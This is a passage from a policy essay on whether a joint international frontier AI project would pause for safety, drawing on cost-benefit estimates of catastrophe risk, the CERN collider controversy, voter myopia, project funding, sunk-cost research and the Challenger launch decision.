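Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, mostly against pandemics, with smaller sums for AI safety and nuclear risk. It would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, they think, cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world will have fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such an event. The package would therefore save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They assume the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it at 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of it, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

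The argument depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which they support only with a plausibility check. They ask readers to imagine all the ways the decade might go and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their own best guess is 0.5 points. Using that figure, the department's main value of $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

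Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, similarly finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile in most versions of his model, even when it gives no weight to future generations. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

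Neither work deals with pauses, but the same method can be applied to them. Leaving 100 one-gigawatt sites idle for a year would cost about $495 billion at the rates estimated earlier. Before discounting, and at the lowest value of a life, that would be worthwhile for the United States alone if it cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.04 percentage points. Giving up a tenth of a year's consumption, about $4,000 a person, would be worthwhile for a cut of 0.1 points. If the risk is 20% and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the cut is two points, about 14 times the cut needed to justify both costs.

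That sum leaves out delayed cures, the main harm from waiting in Bostrom's model. Even with them included, counting only the members gives a similar wait to counting everyone, provided the cures reach everyone. The founding countries have older populations than the world as a whole, and about 1% of their people die each year, compared with 0.75% worldwide. In Bostrom's timing formula, with a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress a year, a planner who counts only the founders' citizens waits about nine years, and one who counts everybody waits about 11. But if cures spread freely, many outsiders might want an earlier launch than the members do, because, as Bostrom points out, people in poor countries have fewer years left on average, despite their younger populations.

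Members' fear for their own lives would give them most of the reason they need to pause over a risk of extinction, and the multiple of seven greatly exaggerates the problem there. That fear would give them much less reason to pause over harms they could escape. An event that killed five billion people could, in principle, spare every founding country. So could a war in which a member used the project's AI against an outsider, or a collapse in export earnings in countries whose workers AI had replaced. A project that took its own survival seriously might pause over a risk of extinction but continue despite these other dangers.

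Self-interest also has to motivate the people who make decisions. Shulman and Thornley observe that many people would benefit from a safer world, but few have a self-interested reason to work for one, because whoever does the work bears much of the burden and gets a tiny part of the benefit. They add that politicians gain little by acting when most voters don't know about the risks. Politicians have even less reason to act because most of the benefit of a pause would come after the next election.

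### The Large Hadron Collider

Governments have already run a joint project that some outsiders believed could destroy the world. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, built the Large Hadron Collider, and critics feared that its collisions could make tiny black holes that would persist, grow and swallow the Earth.

*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009) reports that each of CERN's 20 member states had one vote on its governing council, which settled most questions by simple majority. The United States was an observer. CERN was also immune from legal process in its two host countries, so people living above the tunnel could not bring an ordinary lawsuit against it at home.

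CERN's own physicists did most of the safety work. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) traces how the safety arguments changed. Physicists' assurances from 1999 turned out to be substantially mistaken as theory developed, and CERN accepted that it needed to do more. In 2003 a CERN group concluded that any black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists expect from theory but have never observed in a real black hole. By 2008 CERN no longer wanted to rely on Hawking radiation alone and based its case on several independent arguments.

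*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), which had five authors, four of them from CERN, argues that cosmic rays have struck the Earth for billions of years at energies higher than the collider's without destroying it. Critics replied that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. The review therefore also relies on white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast-moving black hole. Their survival indicates that such collisions do no harm.

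A federal court in Hawaii dismissed opponents' suit against the US Department of Energy in 2008 for lack of jurisdiction, and by the end of 2009 no court anywhere had ruled on whether the collider was safe. Johnson thinks a judge would have struggled to do so, because every possible expert witness had a personal stake, either in a career in physics or in not being killed by a black hole. Shortly before the collider started, Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the review, and a colleague answered some but not all of the critic Rainer Plaga's objections. The collider then ran without disaster, but this is weak evidence about the quality of the review, since a machine with a 1% chance of destroying the world would probably have run safely too.

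Outsiders could not make CERN stop, but their doubts about its old safety arguments led it to replace them with better ones. They could do this because the physics was public, whereas a frontier AI project would keep its models and many of its test results secret, partly so that other countries could not steal them. Cosmic rays had also produced collisions similar to the collider's many times, but there is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligence.

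CERN's members also had little to gain at outsiders' expense, since it publishes its results and pays no dividends. Even so, outsiders had no forum that could hear their case. An AI project with large profits to divide would have more reason to exclude outsiders. Its founders would probably also give it similar immunity, as governments usually do for international organisations. The reference project's draft treaty provides no court or complaints procedure for non-members.

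### People who do not exist yet

Unlike outsiders alive today, people not yet born cannot object to a launch, and their interests differ from those of the living. A person alive today may die if a cure arrives ten years late. People who would be born in 2300 lose almost nothing from the same delay, but they would never exist if the launch ended humanity.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, works out the implications of an impersonal view, which counts possible future lives as much as present ones. He estimates that the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could support about 10²³ biological humans at a time. Each second of delay in settling them therefore loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

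Bostrom concludes that someone who holds this view should put safety ahead of speed whenever they conflict, because galaxies last for billions of years. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a one-year delay wastes a billionth of what they could support, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about a hundredth. The cut is therefore worth a delay of about 10 million years (Bostrom says "over 10 million years"). He wrote that someone who counts only people who already exist or will exist anyway would have to balance safety against speed, and his later timing models do that.

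The impersonal view would not justify a pause of 10 million years in practice, because steady safety work would make the launch risk negligible long before then. The length of the pause it would justify depends mainly on the risk that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity during the wait. The table uses the timing rule that compares the launch risk with this background risk, adds a yearly loss of one part in a billion for wasted stars, and assumes a 20% starting launch risk and 10% safety progress a year.

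| Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 8 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years |
| None | 1 in 100 million | 160 years |

For comparison, the planner who counted only living people waited eight months or 11 years on the same inputs, depending on the death rate. The gap widens when safety research is slow. At 1% progress a year and a background risk of 0.1%, the impersonal planner waits 79 years, while the planner who counts only living people launches at once. Members who ignored future people would therefore be most likely to pause too briefly when research was slow. But the impersonal view does not favour a permanent pause, because never settling the stars would lose nearly as much as extinction.

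Many people reject this view. They deny that it is a loss if someone never comes into existence, since nobody is there to suffer it. Shulman and Thornley also object that the view, taken seriously, would require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, or to build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. They think no democracy could keep such a policy in place, and that advocates should not push for one.

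The philosopher David Thorstad has a different objection, which Harris outlines in *Summary*. The more dangerous the future is, the less there is to gain by surviving the present. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds only about five years to humanity's expected future. If every century carries a 1% risk, the same cut adds a hundred years. Someone who believes the risk is high and lasting should therefore care about extinction, but not enough to let it outweigh everything else. The objection is much weaker if AI is a single dangerous step after which the risk stays low, as many supporters of a pause believe.

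### What voters would pay for the future

Shulman and Thornley suggest a middle course. Governments should count what citizens would willingly pay for the sake of future generations, and advocates should try to raise that amount by persuasion. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year each, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. That would cover much of the cost of refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild, but it would pay to keep a single one-gigawatt site idle for only four months.

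Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a policy devoted to the distant future, because the best measures already pass the ordinary test. That is plausible for laboratory safety and AI research, but much less so for a long pause, which would mainly burden living people by depriving them of cures and goods. They list those losses among the burdens that make a strong future-minded policy unacceptable to voters. A pause of a year or two might pass the ordinary test, but the decades-long pauses in the table would need voters who cared far more about their descendants than governments now assume.

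People's concern for the future can change, though. In one survey, 23% of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to think about long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future lives would be much better than present ones. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so the results are weak evidence of how people would vote on a pause that delayed their own treatment.

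### Giving outsiders a stake or a voice

The most direct remedy is to give outsiders more equity, but this would lower the founders' multiple only if the equity came from the founders. Giving away the 23% reserved for later investors would make outsiders richer but leave the multiple at 7, because the founders would still hold 67%. To halve the multiple, the founders would have to cut their holding to about a third, which the American majority rules out. Treaty promises to share cures and cheap AI services would do more, since they change what the founders gain relative to everyone else without changing who controls the votes.

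The 10% grant would give non-members a modest income and hardly any influence. Half is divided equally among countries and half by population, so India, with about 18% of the world's people, would get roughly 1%. Board seats go to countries with more than 1% of the investment, and the free grant would not count toward that. Members would also vote on which non-members were in good standing, so a country that complained too much about safety might worry about losing its share. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

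Compensation, the standard remedy for pollution, could work for smaller accidents if the project set money aside in advance. It could not work after human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or claim it.

Outside reviewers would help most if non-members chose them and they could publish without the project's permission. They would need both access to decisions and full freedom to publish. The collider's critics could publish freely but had no access to decisions, while METR had some access to OpenAI but not full freedom to publish. Security officials would resist, because a reviewer from a rival state might be a spy. As a compromise, non-members could pick reviewers from countries that the project trusts, but the founders would then still have a veto over who reviews the project.

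Governments could also easily order the project's analysts to count the risk to foreigners, though such an order would be easy to withdraw. The Biden administration counted harm to people abroad when it estimated the damage from carbon dioxide, and Shulman and Thornley note that this changed the balance on important decisions, such as rules for power plants.

A few countries have tried having a permanent office represent future people. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can review their decisions and make recommendations, and a body that rejects a recommendation has to explain why, but the commissioner can't overrule anyone. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed. The First Minister cited its cost and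 environmental impact, so it is hard to tell how much the commissioner's opposition mattered.

Hungary's parliament set up a commissioner for future generations who took office in 2008 and could investigate complaints about the environment. From 2012, a new constitution made the role a deputy's post within a general ombudsman's office. The governing parties had the two-thirds majority this required. Amending the reference project's treaty also takes two-thirds of the votes, so the founders' 67% would be just enough to abolish such an office without any outsider's consent.

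## Elections and impatient member governments

A government might refuse even a pause that easily passes Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test, because voters judge governments on what they can see. In the earlier case, a year of safety work cuts the risk at launch from 20% to 18%. If 100 such worlds all wait the year, the launch would have gone well without the wait in 80 of them, and it goes badly despite the wait in 18. The pause saves the other two, but nobody there can tell that an earlier launch would have failed. In all 82 worlds where voters survive, they see a successful launch that came a year late.

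Voters see the costs of a pause from the first day, including idle chips, slower growth and delays to new medical treatments. In *The Politics of When*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2008) quotes the economist William Nordhaus's prediction that even a perfect democracy whose voters judge parties on their record "will make decisions biased against future generations". In decisions about pausing AI, that bias could also hurt current voters.

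### Votes for relief and votes for prevention

The best-known evidence on this comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes for the president's party in about 3,100 American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, after allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

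Raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the president's party's vote share in the county by about 0.77 percentage points. Overall, each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented about $15 of future damage. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

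Simple impatience does not explain this pattern. Voters ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, and relief won about as many votes whether Healy and Malhotra counted three years of spending or only the final year. Voters rewarded money paid directly to individuals, but not relief that went to whole communities, such as grants for clearing debris. This suggests that a pause would win few votes, because it protects everyone a little and pays nobody directly.

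However, the preparedness budgets in the data behind the voting estimates never exceeded $1.60 per person over three years, so many voters probably never heard of the projects. A halt at the world's only frontier AI project would be widely known.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the conclusion that voters don't care about prevention, arguing that Healy and Malhotra measured votes and never asked people what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% would put relief first. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when people were less worried about Covid, gave similar results.

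They also asked people to rate an imaginary governor seeking re-election, who had or had not raised spending on prevention or relief. They told respondents that any increase had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending. In real referendums from 1990 to 2022, voters approved nine of the 11 disaster-preparedness measures that state legislatures put to them, a slightly higher rate than for legislatures' referendums in general.

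The two findings can both be true, because the survey told people exactly what the governor had done, and few voters know this in real elections. Politicians may also misjudge what the public wants. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* reports a national survey experiment in which the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. If officials wrongly think prevention is unpopular, they have little reason to publicise it, and voters can't reward prevention they don't know about.

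It is less clear how far the survey results apply to a pause. Gilens and colleagues asked about spending money on protection, which usually produces something visible, such as a levee or a stronger school building. During a pause, people would go without something they expected to get, and support might be much lower if respondents were told that a pause would delay a cancer treatment.

Mistrust could also lose a government votes. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models elections in which voters do not know politicians' motives. Fully rational voters in the model keep re-electing leaders who they know spend too little on prevention, partly because heavy spending could be a sign of corruption. A pause based on secret test results would raise similar suspicions. Opponents could claim that the project had failed, or that officials were protecting a favoured industry from AI,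 and the government could not rebut them by publishing the results.

### When governments have accepted early costs

Elected governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades away. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs studies pension reform in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany, and finds that politicians adopt such policies only if they can survive the next election, believe the distant benefits will arrive, and can get past organised interest groups that would rather push the cost onto someone else than pay for a lasting solution.

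By the late 1970s, the United States and Britain expected an ageing population to strain their state pensions. Congress and President Carter responded in 1977 with what was then the largest peacetime tax rise in American history, more than 0.4% of GDP a year at first, to keep benefits steady without another tax rise until 2029. A second reform, in 1983, took more than half a percent of GDP a year until the end of the decade. In 1986, Margaret Thatcher's government cut the pensions of future retirees, and the cuts to the earnings-related pension did not take full effect until 2010.

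This result is surprising, because Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority, while American opponents of a tax rise had many chances to block it. Jacobs argues that groups accept early costs when institutions stop them from shifting the burden to others. A government that is free to shift the cost onto people with less influence, as Thatcher's was, tends to do so.

In this respect the reference project is more like Britain, because its founders could leave outsiders to bear much of the risk. Giving outsiders real power to block a launch might make the founders more willing to pay for safety themselves, but it would also slow every other decision.

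The American reforms also had the advantage of an agreed deadline. In early 1983 the main pension fund was only months from being unable to pay full benefits, and both parties accepted the forecast. In the book's chapter titles, Jacobs calls the American reforms "investment as last resort" and describes Germany's as "constrained by uncertainty". A project deciding whether to pause would usually be closer to the German case, because people would dispute the evidence of danger and nobody could say by what date the project had to act.

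The first hurdle, electoral safety, depends partly on voting systems. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* compares climate policy in rich democracies and concludes that proportional representation makes politicians electorally safer and so freer to impose early costs. Under that system, a party that loses a small share of votes loses only a few seats. Among the nine founders, the Netherlands, Germany and New Zealand use it to elect their parliaments. The United States, which holds 52% of the project's votes, does not, and a swing of one or two points there can decide the presidency.

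### Nine electoral calendars

In a joint project, some member is nearly always preparing for an election. Five of the nine founders (the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany) normally choose their government every four years. Britain's parliament and South Korea's president can serve five years, and parliaments in Australia and New Zealand serve three. If every government lasts its full term, the founders hold about 2.3 elections a year (5/4 + 2/5 + 2/3). American midterms add another 0.25 a year, and early elections would add more.

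The table gives the chance that a pause starting at a random moment overlaps an election. For a year-long pause, the chance of missing all nine is 0.75⁵ × 0.8² × 0.667², or about 7%.

| Length of pause | An election for government in at least one founding country | A US federal election, counting midterms |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
| Three months | 45% | 13% |
| Six months | 71% | 25% |
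| One year | 93% | 50% |
| Two years | Over 99% | 100% |

The second column overstates the problem, because an election in New Zealand would rarely decide what the project does. The American column matters more. By that measure, a pause of a few months would usually fit between elections, but a two-year pause, which a careful planner might well choose, could not.

Real elections also cluster. The American midterms and New Zealand's general election both fall in early November 2026. After that, no founding country has to hold a national election until South Korea chooses a new parliament in April 2028. A year-long pause would fit into that 17-month gap. But South Korea, Japan (for its upper house) and the United States are all due to vote in 2028, and Australia is due to vote around the same time.

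A project cannot choose when warning signs appear, and elections affect politics long before polling day. American presidential candidates usually campaign for more than a year, so a pause throughout 2027 would already be an issue in the 2028 election. An opposition party could promise to end it, and members of the project might then put off difficult decisions until they knew who had won.

### Paying for a project that has stopped

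The project would also depend on annual funding, since the US Congress passes spending bills every year and most parliaments vote on a yearly budget. Officials asking for more money would have to explain what the previous year's funding had achieved, which would be much harder if the machines were idle. Legislators have stopped other programmes by cutting their budgets, and managers who feared the same might avoid announcing a pause in the months before a budget vote.

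In his Forethought note, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade and says governments may find it "politically quite difficult" to invest that much in a single project. Founders invest in proportion to their equity, and because non-members get their 10% free, the holders of the other 90% would pay for everything. If the project sold all the shares on offer, a $1 trillion run would cost the United States $578 billion, or about $1,700 per American. The other eight founders would pay $167 billion, or about $400 per person.

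If the US government borrowed its share of the cost at 4%, the interest alone would be $23 billion a year, close to NASA's yearly budget of about $25 billion, whether or not the project trained anything. MacAskill's estimate may be far too high, since Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run in 2028 will cost less than a hundredth as much. But even at a tenth of his estimate, the US share would be more than twice NASA's yearly budget.

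The reference project would sell its equity in stages to finance successive training runs. A long pause would postpone the next run and probably the next sale, and existing investors would ask when they could expect a return. The companies among them would have no votes, but their shareholders and employees vote in national elections, and large firms know how to lobby finance ministries.

Governments would probably win support for such spending by promising growth and jobs. A pause would delay the growth, so a government that had promised a rapid rise in national income could not keep its promise. It would threaten fewer jobs than politicians might suggest, because AI sites need few long-term staff and a paused site would keep most of them. Construction workers could also carry on if the project kept building during the pause, so a government could keep most of a promise of local jobs.

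### Washington and Beijing in autumn 2026

Leaders' statements in September 2026 show how much resistance a pause would face in the country with the most votes. President Trump said over the weekend of 26 September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Amodei had called for slower progress two weeks earlier.

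On 29 September Trump also signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Four days earlier, the US government had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue between the two countries (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

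Competition with China is one of the main arguments American politicians make against slowing down, and a consolidated project without close rivals would remove it. Trump's promise not to stifle the industry would still stand, because it is also about growth. The dialogue suggests that even a government opposed to slowing down sees some value in hearing about accidents early, but exchanging reports is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping.

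### Fear and blame

Elections could also push governments towards a pause. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, before the Hugging Face break-in and the other incidents of 2026, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, while 9% put speed first. Respondents were choosing between general priorities, so the survey doesn't show that they would accept a year without new models, but a politician who proposed some slowing would start from a popular position.

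In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers behind the prevention survey, says voters are unlikely to punish prevention spending if it is not wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain that it prevents catastrophic losses. A government could try to meet the same conditions for a pause by bringing opposition leaders into the decision before announcing it. The 1983 pension reform came out of a bipartisan commission, and President Reagan won 49 states the following year.

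Politicians also fear blame. Healy and Malhotra found no clear sign that natural disasters by themselves reduce votes for the president's party, but presidents don't cause natural disasters. If a government's own AI project did serious damage, and the press then found that its evaluators had recommended a halt, ministers would have no private company to blame. Fear of blame may be the strongest electoral reason for a joint project to pause, though it works best against medium-sized disasters, since one that killed nearly everyone would leave few voters to punish the government.

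Fear of this kind tends to fade. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of the city's residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters surveyed there chose hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, and some repairs had taken place by then, but Healy and Malhotra take the drop as a sign that even Katrina changed priorities only for a while. If a government paused after a frightening accident, most voters might want to know two years later why it was still waiting.

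New Zealand, one of the nine founders, has had a similar experience. In 2020 Jacinda Ardern's Labour government closed the borders and imposed a strict lockdown against Covid, and that October it won 50% of the vote, the best result for any party there in decades. Three years later, after long restrictions and a sharp rise in prices, Labour got 27%. In 2020 New Zealanders could see on the nightly news what was happening in countries that had acted later, but voters in a country that paused the world's only frontier AI project would have no such comparison.

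## Sunk costs and momentum inside a project

Even if voters and ministers were willing to wait, the people running the project might not be. By the time a warning sign appears, they will have spent years and billions on the system in question. They could have four different reasons for carrying on, which critics of large projects tend to treat as the same mistake.

A sunk cost is money or effort that no present choice can recover. Because it is the same whether a project continues or stops, treating it as a reason to continue is an error, known as honouring sunk costs. In 1981, when Congress was reviewing the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal scheme, Senator Denton argued that stopping after spending $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote him as an example of the error, though they allow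 that he may have had other motives.

A low remaining cost is a sound argument for finishing a project. If one more million will finish something worth two million, the project should spend it, even if the earlier spending was foolish.

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one chose it earlier. The motive is personal, since stopping would mean admitting a mistake. A new manager who did not make the original choice does not have this motive.

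Finally, staff and contractors may gain from continuing. An engineer whose job depends on the project, or a firm that earns a monthly fee from it, can reasonably want it to go on, but the project makes a mistake if it takes their advice without allowing for that interest.

### Two calculations on an unfinished training run

Suppose a project has budgeted $2 billion for a training run and has spent $1.8 billion when it learns that demand is weak and the model will be worth only $500 million. The completed run would lose $1.5 billion overall, but finishing it costs only another $200 million and brings in $500 million, so the project is $300 million better off finishing than stopping.

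Suppose evaluators also find a 5% chance that the finished model would cause an accident costing $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so finishing now is $200 million worse than abandoning the run. The $1.8 billion makes no difference in either case. With these figures, the project should finish at once only if the chance of an accident is below 3%.

It could also pause. Suppose three months' delay costs $60 million and gives engineers time to cut the chance of an accident to 1%.

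| $ million | Finish now | Abandon | Pause, then finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Cost of finishing the run | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Expected cost of an accident | −500 | 0 | −100 |
| Cost of the pause | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Total | −200 | 0 | 140 |

A pause wastes none of the $1.8 billion, because the run can resume from a saved copy. People who hate waste should therefore find a pause much easier to accept than a cancellation. They may still resist it if they suspect that a paused run will never restart.

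### What the experiments found

Arkes and Blumer asked 48 students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the work 90% complete, another firm began selling a plane that was also undetectable by radar, and was faster and cheaper to run. Forty-one students would have spent the last 10% of the budget to finish. Another 60 students read a version in which the company had not started and an employee proposed spending its last $1 million on such a plane. Only 10 would have gone ahead. The result was also 10 out of 60 when the proposed plane would cost $10 million.

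Among other students, those who had already spent money on the plane estimated its chance of financial success at 41% on average, compared with 34% among those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether the optimism led people to continue or the decision to continue made them optimistic. Either way, a project's forecasts of its own success may become less reliable as its spending grows.

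This experiment doesn't fully separate continuing because of money already spent from the sound argument that little remains to be spent. Only the first group could get a $10 million plane for $1 million, and some of them may have thought that even an inferior plane would earn that back. Arkes and Blumer concede that other explanations are possible for the results of their more complicated stories. Their study of theatre tickets is a cleaner test. They randomly assigned season-ticket buyers to pay the full price of $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, and those with either discount used 3.3. The difference disappeared in the second half of the season, and the sample was only 54 people.

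In another experiment, about a third of the students chose a ski trip they expected to enjoy less, because they had paid more for it. Students whose economics course had covered sunk costs that semester did so about as often as students who had never studied economics.

Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from more than 40 studies. In decisions about whether to put more money into a project, earlier spending raised people's willingness to continue by 0.44 standard deviations. The typical person with a large sunk cost was keener to continue than about two-thirds of people with little or none. The effect was stronger when more time had passed between the first investment and the later decision, so it may be stronger in a project that lasts a decade. But most of the studies used students and imaginary money, and only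 three samples consisted of non-students who were familiar with economic decisions. Roth and colleagues also warn that many of the results may reflect other influences, such as a wish to finish what is nearly complete.

The evidence on escalation of commitment is weaker. In the founding experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for product development, and others were told someone else had chosen. After reading five years of good or bad results, they divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students who had chosen a failing division gave it about $13 million, compared with about $9 million from those who had inherited the failure.

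Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers and did not reproduce his result. Participants gave more to whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect. However, Staw had asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly, and the 2021 study left that step out. This could matter if people defend a decision mainly after arguing for it in writing, since officials who run large projects often write such justifications. A preregistered repeat, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

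If personal responsibility were the main problem, a project could let somebody new decide whether to continue. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for it. But in eight experiments with 6,076 participants, Olivola (2018), in *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect*, found that people also honour sunk costs that somebody else has paid. A government that inherited an AI project from the party it defeated might therefore be reluctant to write off the investment.

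In some studies, people with real stakes or relevant experience are less swayed by sunk costs. Roth and colleagues describe a computer game in which players paid to sail to islands and dig for treasure. Most players ignored the cost of the voyage when deciding whether to keep digging. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a plainly better one. Only 23% kept the worse ticket, and attachment to something they already owned explained about a third of that. Garland and colleagues (1990) gave geologists scenarios about drilling for oil. The more dry wells the company had already drilled, the less willing the geologists were to pay for another, because they treated each dry well as evidence about the next.

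Experienced AI researchers might likewise abandon a run that keeps producing alarming behaviour, but the people around them may reward persistence. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that participants rated decision-makers who put in more money after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there was no earlier investment, the ratings reversed. A project head who halts an expensive programme may therefore look weak even when halting is right.

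### Challenger

The most detailed evidence about momentum inside a large public project comes from NASA. The pressure on the space shuttle's launch schedule came from NASA's own promises rather than from a rival, although Europe's Ariane rocket competed with the shuttle for commercial satellites. NASA had promised cheap, frequent flights into orbit, and it planned to go from nine flights in 1985 to 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Challenger, found that the country's reliance on the shuttle had created "relentless pressure on NASA to increase the flight rate".

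Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, one as a backup, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that gas had burned into one. Tests suggested that a ring could survive worse damage, so NASA kept flying.

During the coldest launch up to then, in January 1985, the joint was at 53°F (12°C) and soot blew past a primary ring. After an April flight, engineers found that a primary ring had failed to seal and that gas had started to burn the backup. In July, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which supervised Thiokol, put a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters there, waived it before every flight that followed. On 31 July, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers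 in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order".

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers notice something the design did not allow for and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, find a reason to think it tolerable, and record it as an acceptable risk. The next flight goes well, which seems to confirm the analysis, and they judge new damage against the damage they have already accepted. In Vaughan's account, this can happen without anyone breaking a rule or gambling knowingly. NASA's managers followed their procedures and believed the evidence supported flying, so replacing them with more conscientious people might have changed little.

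NASA had argued that because a ring had eroded by only a third of the depth at which it would fail, it had a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that engineers did not understand the joint. He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000.

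The 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If each flight had a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 79%. At a 4% chance of disaster per flight, it would still be 38%.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with the forecast far below freezing, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the recommendation over the objections of Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson. Marshall did not report the dispute to the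 NASA officials who had the final say on the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove a launch was safe. Their evidence looked inconclusive because rings had been damaged in warm weather as well as cold. The pattern became much clearer when the commission later included the flights without damage. All four of the coldest flights had damaged rings, compared with three of about 20 warmer ones. Those figures were available before the launch, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their case.

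The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position "to accommodate a major customer". The managers knew the same facts as the engineers, but they also had a contract to protect.

### Columbia

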